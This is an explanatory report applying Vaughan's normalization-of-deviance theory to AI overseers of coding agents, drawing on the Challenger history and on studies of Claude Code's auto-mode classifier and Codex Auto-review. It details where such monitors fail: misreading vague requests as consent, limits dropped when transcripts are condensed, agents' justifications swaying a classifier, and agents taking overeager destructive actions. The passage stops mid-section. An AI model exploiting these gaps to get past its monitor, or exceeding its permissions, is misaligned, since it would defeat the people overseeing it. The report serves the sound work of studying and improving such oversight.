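# Would an AI overseer of other AIs normalize deviance the way human teams do?

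## What normalization of deviance is, and what an AI overseer is

Normalization of deviance occurs when people accept a departure from a standard, see no harm follow, and come to treat the departure as part of the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named it in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing the seven astronauts aboard. Researchers have since applied the idea to aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other hazardous work.

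An AI overseer is any AI model that judges another model's actions or outputs. AI companies and their customers use overseers to approve coding agents' commands, grade answers, and look for misconduct in more text than human staff could read. Overseers make mistakes, and many of the things they wrongly approve cause no visible harm. NASA's engineers were in a similar position when they gradually accepted more damage to the shuttle's boosters. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI overseer's standard loosens in the same way, and the human case shows what to look for.

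### The booster joints

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters from steel segments. A primary rubber O-ring sealed each joint between segments, with a secondary ring behind it as a backup, and putty shielded both rings from the burning fuel. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the acceptable amount of erosion was in effect zero.

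Trouble with the design appeared before any shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a casing with water and found that the joint opened under load, though its engineers had calculated that it would close. An open joint could leave the secondary ring unable to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979, but the design stayed. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that it had no dependable backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle. In March 1983 NASA headquarters waived the program's redundancy requirement for the joint.

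By then, inspectors had already found erosion 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) deep on a primary ring, after the second shuttle mission in November 1981. No one reported it at the next top-level readiness review. When two more primary rings came back eroded in February 1984, Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. On March 30 the top-level review approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur. The standard had changed from no erosion to up to 0.090 inches, and the depth tested was only about 5.5 percent greater than that.

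The limit then stretched to cover new kinds of damage, as the Commission's flight history shows:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Primary ring eroded by 0.053 in. | Further flights, with no stated limit |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in two joints | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 in. |
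| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings; first heat effect on a secondary ring | Gas passing the primary ring, as a condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | Primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 in.; secondary ring by 0.032 in. | Further flights, under a formal constraint that a manager waived each time |

No primary ring recovered from the joints between segments ever showed deeper erosion than the one from 1981, but the range of events that counted as normal grew.

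The damage to the nozzle joint on STS 51-B should have broken the pattern. The joint's primary ring had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum, because the calculation assumed that the ring would seal and this one never had. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. He reasoned that a leak check at too low a pressure had missed a bad ring, and that a check at 200 pounds per square inch would catch the next one. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the same kind of analysis was suspect for the other joints too. Both organizations also knew that higher test pressure blew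 holes in the putty, which let gas jets reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent.

### The night before the launch

Cold made the problem worse. STS 51-C flew with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature until then, and came back with thick black soot between them. Thiokol's bench tests, reported in June 1985, measured how well a compressed ring springs back to stay in contact with moving metal. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

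On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The Presidential Commission reconstructed that evening's teleconference, which began at 8:45 p.m., from testimony. Thiokol's engineers presented their data, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successes under the old ones. At about 10:30, Thiokol's staff left the line to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour after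 leaving the line, Thiokol returned and recommended launching. The Commission lists the joint temperature the next morning as 31°F.

Lund later explained the reversal by a change in the burden of proof. In earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. Even the engineers who argued for caution based their temperature limit on a risk NASA had already got away with. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown and returned, on STS 51-C, the flight whose damage had alarmed them in the first place.

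The managers could have done a better analysis. They compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, compared the practice to Russian roulette. The comparison suggests that NASA and Thiokol knew the odds, a view Vaughan rejects in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Using interviews, hearing transcripts and more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she found that actions the Commission had treated as rule violations followed NASA's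 rules, and concluded that the disaster came "from mistake, not misconduct".

In Vaughan's account, the same cycle kept repeating. Damage appeared, and the engineers officially recorded it as a raised risk. They then analyzed it, found a local cause, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew and returned. Each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one, and nobody compared it with the 1977 standard. She names three causes that worked together.

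One was the booster engineers' shared interpretation of damage. They expected a new, reusable vehicle to come back with some damage, so damage alone did not alarm them. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how the pattern of evidence kept them calm. Signals were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the last repair had worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. In time the signals became routine, and the engineers began to see frequent erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, a belief that every safe return strengthened.

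The same people also faced production pressure from outside, because NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. Managers stopped flights for dangers they considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no time for a long investigation of an ambiguous fault that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

Vaughan calls the remaining cause structural secrecy. The four levels of flight review depended on the booster group for their facts, and reports lost detail as they moved up, though nobody hid the erosion. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the damage to STS 51-C reached the top level as a single chart, with no mention of temperature. The internal safety office got its money and authority from the organization it was supposed to check, and it could not run its own tests.

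The pattern recurred despite the reforms that followed. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to tolerate it. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the *Columbia* investigation, found the same three causes as 17 years earlier.

A fair objection is that investigators know these histories because they ended in disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to the companies that build AI, concedes that the full record of such a process exists only after the failure the theory predicts. Commissions of inquiry do not investigate organizations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right. The shuttle record also has no control group, so we cannot tell from it how much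 of the change came from the safe returns and how much from the schedule.

### Near misses under controlled conditions

Experiments on near misses isolate the effect of a harmless outcome. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" to mean an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, through good luck, did not.

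In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. They credited the manager for the near miss even though luck had kept it from becoming a failure.

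Further studies looked at what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave every participant data on past failures and only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Near-miss information could lead people to choose a riskier option. The explanation is that felt risk can differ from calculated risk, so people can know the same odds and still feel safer because nothing bad happened last time.

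The effect varies. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risk when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and colleagues found that NASA staff recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project (described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). For an AI overseer, this suggests that the wording of a past record could matter as much as its contents. For example, the same event might be recorded as "approved, no incident" or as "approved, and nothing had been checked".

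These studies are good evidence that a harmless outcome can make a judgment more lenient, but they provide much less evidence about a long series of judgments in which each one becomes the baseline for the next.

### Four tests

The theory and the experiments together yield four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them before the name fits.

Normalization of deviance requires a change in the overseer's standard. An overseer that was always lenient has a bad standard, but it hasn't come to accept anything it used to reject. A change can be shown by giving the overseer the same item, or one of equal seriousness, at different points and getting different verdicts. This report calls such a change drift, whether the overseer becomes stricter or more lenient.

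To count as normalization of deviance, the drift must also be toward acceptance. An overseer that becomes stricter after a run of approvals has drifted in the opposite direction, and an average over many items can hide both kinds of drift.

Past acceptance without harm has to be the cause, and this is the hardest condition to establish. It requires a comparison in which the overseer handles as many items over as long a session, but with a different history, such as earlier refusals or approvals of plainly acceptable material.

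Finally, the standard has to keep loosening as approvals add up. If it loosens slightly once, and is no looser after fifty approvals than after one, that is an ordinary bias. At NASA, each anomaly that engineers accepted widened the range they used to judge the next one.

*Challenger* clearly meets the conditions on movement, direction and accumulation. Vaughan's documents are strong evidence that it also meets the condition on cause, since they show engineers citing past flights as their reason, but schedule pressure grew over the same years.

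Two other processes produce a similar rise in approvals, and one is fatigue. A tired reviewer reads less carefully and lets more through, even after a morning of refusing everything, but recovers with rest. Human supervisors of coding agents experience approval fatigue, in which they click "yes" to request after request. Unlike normalization, fatigue depends on how much a reviewer has handled rather than on what the reviewer accepted and what happened afterward.

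Justified learning is harder to distinguish from normalization of deviance, because both respond to experience. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner is right to stop evacuating the house. The difference is whether the experience is good evidence about the danger. A clean record is often weaker evidence than it seems. If every shuttle flight had an independent 12 percent chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Mulloy's 24 successes were therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted. Those flights had also all launched in warmer weather.

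Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from normalization in company policies by whether revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. An experimenter can test an AI overseer more directly by holding the information about an item constant and changing only the history of approvals around it.

### Vaughan's term in writing about AI

Most writing that connects Vaughan to AI is about people. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organizations behind *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They argue that each release without a catastrophe lowers the demand for evidence about the next one, and that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift. They rely on analogy, and accept that their observations would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions.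 In a related essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies come to treat the output of language models as dependable because no attack has hurt them yet.

In both, people's standards slip as they grow too comfortable with AI. An AI overseer's own standard is separate from theirs. A company could stay properly wary while its monitor applied a looser standard, or operators could stop reading alerts from a monitor whose standard hadn't changed.

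### Overseers, and where their past can be kept

AI overseers include monitors, LLM judges and constitutional critics. A monitor reads the actions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. Many monitors return a suspicion score, and their operators choose the score that triggers an alert. An LLM judge, also called an auto-rater, is a language model that grades outputs. Developers use judges to compare models and also to train them. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, so the judge's leniency affects that model's behavior too. A constitutional critic criticizes or ranks outputs against a written list of principles. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. A model criticizes and revises draft answers using a principle, a model then ranks pairs of answers, and the rankings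 serve as training data.

None of these systems accumulates experience the way an engineer does. A language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, change only when someone trains it. A model that starts a new session has no trace of the approvals it gave an hour ago unless someone supplies a record of them. An AI overseer can therefore normalize deviance only if information about past decisions is stored somewhere, and there are three places to store it.

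The context is the text the model reads when it makes a decision. It may include the conversation so far, a list of earlier verdicts, or notes saved from a previous session. Models adjust to examples in their context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning, so twenty approvals of borderline requests may act as examples of how to treat the next one. This influence should disappear when the record is removed, so researchers can easily test for it by giving the model the same item with and without the record.

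Past decisions change the overseer's weights if a developer trains it on its own earlier verdicts, or on outcomes that count an approval as correct when no one reports a problem afterward. This change persists in every new session, and deleting a log will not undo it. To detect it, an evaluator has to give the same items to the versions from before and after training.

People can revise an overseer's written rules and thresholds in response to past results. Suppose that a monitor alerts its operators at a suspicion score of 6 out of 10, and that every alert for a month turns out to be a nuisance. The operators raise the threshold to 8. The model would still give each item the same score as before, but the system now lets more items through. If this is normalization, it is the human kind that Vaughan described, with an AI model as the instrument, and the evidence for it is in the revision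 history of the rules.

Not all of Vaughan's causes apply in these three places. A model has no launch schedule of its own and no career to protect, so production pressure probably acts mainly through the people who set thresholds and choose training data. Structural secrecy applies more closely, because an overseer that reads only an agent's summary of its work depends on that agent for its facts, much as NASA's top-level review depended on the booster group.

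### Measuring a standard

A rise in approvals can mean that an overseer has become more tolerant, that it has become worse at its job, or that the agents it watches have started to behave better. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study radar and perception, separates these possibilities. It starts from two rates, and both require someone to know which items were really violations:

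- detection rate, H = violations flagged ÷ all violations
- false-alarm rate, F = acceptable items flagged ÷ all acceptable items

The theory treats each item as giving the overseer some amount of evidence of wrongdoing. Violations give more on average, but the two groups overlap. In the standard model both follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, counted in standard deviations, is the discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The overseer flags an item when the evidence passes a cutoff, and the position of that cutoff is the criterion, c. An evaluator can compute both from the two rates:

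d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A criterion of zero lies midway between the peaks. A higher one means that the overseer needs more evidence before it flags anything, and leniency is a move in that direction. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Overseer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
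|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After becoming more lenient | 69% | 5% | 2.14 | 0.57 |
| After becoming less discriminating | 81% | 33% | 1.32 | −0.22 |

The lenient overseer distinguishes violations from acceptable items as well as before, but it now misses 31 of every 100 violations, up from 10. Its false alarms have fallen by three quarters, which may well please its operators. The less discriminating overseer misses more violations and also raises more false alarms, which is closer to what one would expect from a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully. Normalization of deviance predicts a rising criterion, which is the lenient overseer's change. If a study reports only how many violations got through, readers cannot tell which of the two changes occurred.

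A rising criterion is not always an error, either. For an overseer that wants to keep the total cost of its mistakes as low as possible, the best setting under the same model is

c = ln(β) ÷ d′, with β = (acceptable items ÷ violations) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When violations really become rarer, β rises and a more lenient criterion is correct. This is the formal version of justified learning. Such learning could go wrong if an overseer estimates the frequency of violations from its own record. If 20 percent of items are violations, and the overseer catches 69 percent of them and counts every item it approved as harmless, it will estimate a violation rate of about 14 percent, leaving false alarms aside. If it adjusted to that figure, it would raise its criterion, miss more violations, and record even fewer the next time.

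## Human approvers and an AI classifier over long coding sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In manual mode it asks first, and the user approves or refuses. In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a monitor called the classifier makes those decisions. Users and the classifier both review a long series of requests that are nearly all harmless, so comparing them can show whether either approves more as the series goes on.

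Anthropic published such a comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

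The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published totals also fix how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person reviewing the commands that the classifier let through would have added little, since testers stopped only 6 of those 116. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation prompts do not produce safe behavior, but noted that auto mode would still have missed 11 percent of the harmful actions.

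The more important result for normalization of deviance is that the share of dangerous commands testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. Its article doesn't include the commands or a false-alarm rate, so a classifier that blocked far too many harmless commands would have scored just as well. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the test result but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent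 of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Why the testers blocked less

Comparing early and late prompts is sound only if the dangerous command's position was random. Anthropic writes that the swap came "partway through each session" but does not report randomizing its position, or how many testers saw the command early and how many late. Without randomization, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the swap could differ from the rest. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, and might have been a poor reviewer at the fifth prompt too. The classifier's flat rate is evidence against one alternative explanation, that the late commands were harder to recognize, because the classifier judged the same commands.

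Even if the decline is real, we cannot tell from these figures whether testers grew tired or loosened their standard. Suppose testers begin by refusing 3 percent of harmless prompts, which is about the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. With a detection rate of 17 percent, their discrimination (d′) is about 0.93. If they became more lenient but still read every prompt, d′ would stay the same, and at a detection rate of 5 percent they would refuse about 0.5 percent of harmless prompts. If they kept their standard but clicked "yes" to most prompts unread, both rates would fall in proportion, and testers would refuse about 0.9 percent of harmless prompts. Telling 0.5 from 0.9 percent would take thousands of prompts from late in the session. A break in the middle of the session would be a simpler test, because rest should relieve fatigue but not restore a loosened standard.

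Other figures from Claude Code suggest inattention more than a considered standard. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so people still refuse when they have something worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and file systems, finds that permission prompts often give users little to go on, and it counts an uninformative prompt among the causes in 31 of the reports. The prompts show a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

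The approval rate rose from 93 percent in March 2026 to 97 percent in August. Over the same period the agent changed and some users moved to auto mode, so the rise does not show that individual users became laxer.

Reviewers of AI-written code on GitHub approve more of it as the months pass, a change that tiredness within one sitting cannot explain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last, and it tended to fall most among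 the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

The obvious rival explanation is that the agents' code got better, so approving more of it would be justified. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and say they cannot rule this out. They do show that the typical pull request did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because experience and date rise together for any one reviewer. The drop in comments favors habit over better code, although better code would also need fewer comments.

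In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under deadline pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A permission system that learned from such approvals would treat a tired person's clicks as considered preferences.

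### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives much less information than a person at the keyboard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, describes the classifier's input as the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions the agent attempts. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results the tools return. If a user asks for a cleanup of old branches and the agent tries to delete a batch of them from a shared server, the classifier receives the request and the delete command, but not the agent's explanation or the list of branches the agent found.

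Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. One of its examples of such an excuse is "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Removing these sentences eliminates one way that past approvals could make the classifier more lenient later. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on a set of dangerous actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

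The classifier decides in two stages. In the first, it answers "yes" or "no" to blocking, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "yes", the second stage gives it the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted:

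| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overeager actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 false alarms but lets through five or six more of the overeager actions. In signal detection theory, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the criterion from about −0.07 to 0.85, so the full system is more discriminating and more lenient than its first stage. Anthropic chose that leniency when it designed the system, and it stays the same throughout a session.

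The 17 percent miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed. A 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also collected the 52 from cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set.

This design gives the classifier little evidence that could teach it a laxer standard. Its instructions are a fixed template, with places for a user's own rules, and it carries no memory from one session to the next. It does not see what an approved command did, so it cannot observe that no harm followed. NASA's engineers did observe this after each flight, and it reassured them. A refusal goes back to the agent as a tool result, and Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input, so the classifier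 has little evidence of its own earlier verdicts. OpenAI's Codex Auto-review, by contrast, keeps its earlier decisions.

Claude Code itself stores a little more. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, it can reuse an approval for a network address until new content enters the conversation, after which the classifier checks again. It also counts refusals, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. The most disputed actions then go to a human approver, who by Anthropic's own figures is least likely to stop a dangerous one late in a long session.

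The classifier does, however, read the user's earlier messages and most of the agent's earlier commands, and this transcript grows as the session continues. A flat block rate after 50 prompts is therefore some evidence that a long run of ordinary work does not loosen the classifier's standard. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the classifier in the August study read each tester's whole session or only the planted command and a little text around it, and Anthropic does not say which. If it read only the command, the block rate would have stayed flat because the classifier never saw the earlier work.

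The study also planted one abrupt danger in each session, whereas the damage at NASA grew gradually. A classifier could reliably stop a sudden command to erase a database and still accept a series of commands, each slightly riskier than the last. To test for that, an experimenter would have to fill the earlier part of the session with borderline approvals.

### Earlier approval mistaken for consent

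In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. An earlier approval of a similar action could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" and failing to check whether the consent covered everything the new action would do. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

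The classifier's error with earlier approvals is its closest known behavior to normalization of deviance, because one acceptance makes the next more likely. But a single approval is enough to cause the error, and Anthropic does not report whether more approvals make it worse, or how many of the nine or so misses involved an earlier approval rather than a loosely worded request. There is also no evidence that the absence of harm plays a part. So far this is an ordinary bias in reading consent. It can appear at the start of a session, and nobody has shown that it builds up.

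Independent tests support the view that vague consent is the weak point. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 software-operations tasks with deliberately vague limits, and auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that overstepped them. Part of the reason was that more than a third of all the actions that changed anything were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test a later version of Claude Code alongside two other products. The published error rates for the classifier vary widely:

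| Test | Actions out of bounds that it approved | Acceptable actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: employees' real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, April: vague requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August: planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November: vague requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

These rates do not show a standard changing over time, because the items differ and so does the model behind the classifier. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload and do not treat it as a contradiction.

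Most of the checkers' misses in Yang and colleagues' study came from missing information. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of work tickets. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's classifier approved 2 of 24 out-of-bounds actions instead of 16, and its false alarms fell from 42 to 2 percent. If the classifier's standard had loosened, telling it the limits would not have made it both stricter and more accurate.

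In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues ran the classifier three times on those 24 actions with the original requests. It approved 13, 10 and 16 of them, though neither the actions nor the requests had changed. With so few items, a real shift of ten percentage points would be indistinguishable from this variation, so a study of drift needs many items and repeated verdicts on each.

A long session can also make the classifier more permissive in another way. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the limit. But Anthropic explains that Claude Code does not store such limits as rules. The classifier rereads them in the transcript at each check, and when a conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it and may drop the message that set the limit. The classifier could then approve a push it would have blocked earlier.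 This drift toward acceptance would result from lost text rather than a record of harmless pushes.

### Standing permissions

Claude Code users who tire of approval prompts can write allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance and stay in force in later sessions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had allowed nearly any command. Five percent of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

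These figures show people changing the rules toward acceptance. It is less clear whether a history of harmless approvals caused the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the choice to approve automatically to the number of prompts, since users would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. That resembles the schedule pressure at NASA more than growing confidence in the agent. Automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of the study's 290 reports, but the reports cannot show how risky the practice is without a count of the sessions in which it did no harm.

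Experienced users give the agent more freedom than new users, who let it run without any prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes an earlier study by Anthropic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch and step in, in which case a rising share of automatic approvals overstates how much supervision they have given up.

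Auto mode undoes part of this loosening. While it is on, Claude Code suspends the broad rules that would let commands skip the classifier but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still let a destructive variant of a command run without the classifier checking it, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

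Users can also loosen the classifier's instructions. The guide recommends adding an exception when the classifier repeatedly flags a routine pattern. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a description of the user's trusted environment, using the network hosts, storage locations and command names from recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. If the user accepts it, the classifier can come to trust destinations that the agent has already used. This will often correct a real mistake, because the classifier starts with no information about a company's own servers, but it also lets accepted practice become the written standard.

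Anthropic revises the default rules too, loosening some and adding others. The classifier once blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch, which usually holds the main version of the code. Later releases allowed routine pushes there, and then pushes in general, subject to checks on their content. Over the same releases, Anthropic added dozens of blocks, including ones on disabling security tests and deleting shared temporary files by wildcard.

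## A reviewer agent that keeps its earlier decisions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a monitor called Auto-review that reads its own earlier verdicts when it makes the next one. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask before going beyond those limits, for example to contact a website. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to Auto-review, a separate Codex agent that approves or denies each one.

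OpenAI built Auto-review partly because people were handling approval requests badly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe users who switched the sandbox off, approved commands they did not fully understand, or wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI assigned the reviews to a separate agent because the main agent is optimized to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle.

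Their illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use covers 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. It reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on two sets of requests. It approved 99.1 percent of sampled real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. It denied 90.3 percent of synthetic "overeager" cases, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. If every request in the first set was acceptable, these rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 3.7 and a criterion of about 0.53, so the reviewer leans toward approval. These estimates are rough because one rate comes from real requests and the other from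 synthetic ones, and because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent, the reviewer would deny six or seven of 720 acceptable requests, so false alarms could account for all seven denials in the snapshot. In ordinary use, the reviewer's record may contain hardly any violations that it caught.

### What the reviewer reads

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact action that the Codex agent proposes. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, but rarely does.

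OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* includes an example of the format. A user asks Codex to find out why uploads to a website are failing, and later tells it to try again with network access if the request looks correct. The transcript then shows the upload command and that the sandbox blocked it. The request to contact the website, which the reviewer has to judge, appears below that.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives the results of commands, so it can read that a command it approved earlier ran without trouble.

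### From a cleared history to a kept one

The documentation does not mention earlier reviews, but Codex's open-source code, which calls the reviewer "guardian", shows how OpenAI has handled them. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* (2026), a tracker page named after the OpenAI engineer who made the early changes, reproduces the messages that accompanied those changes.

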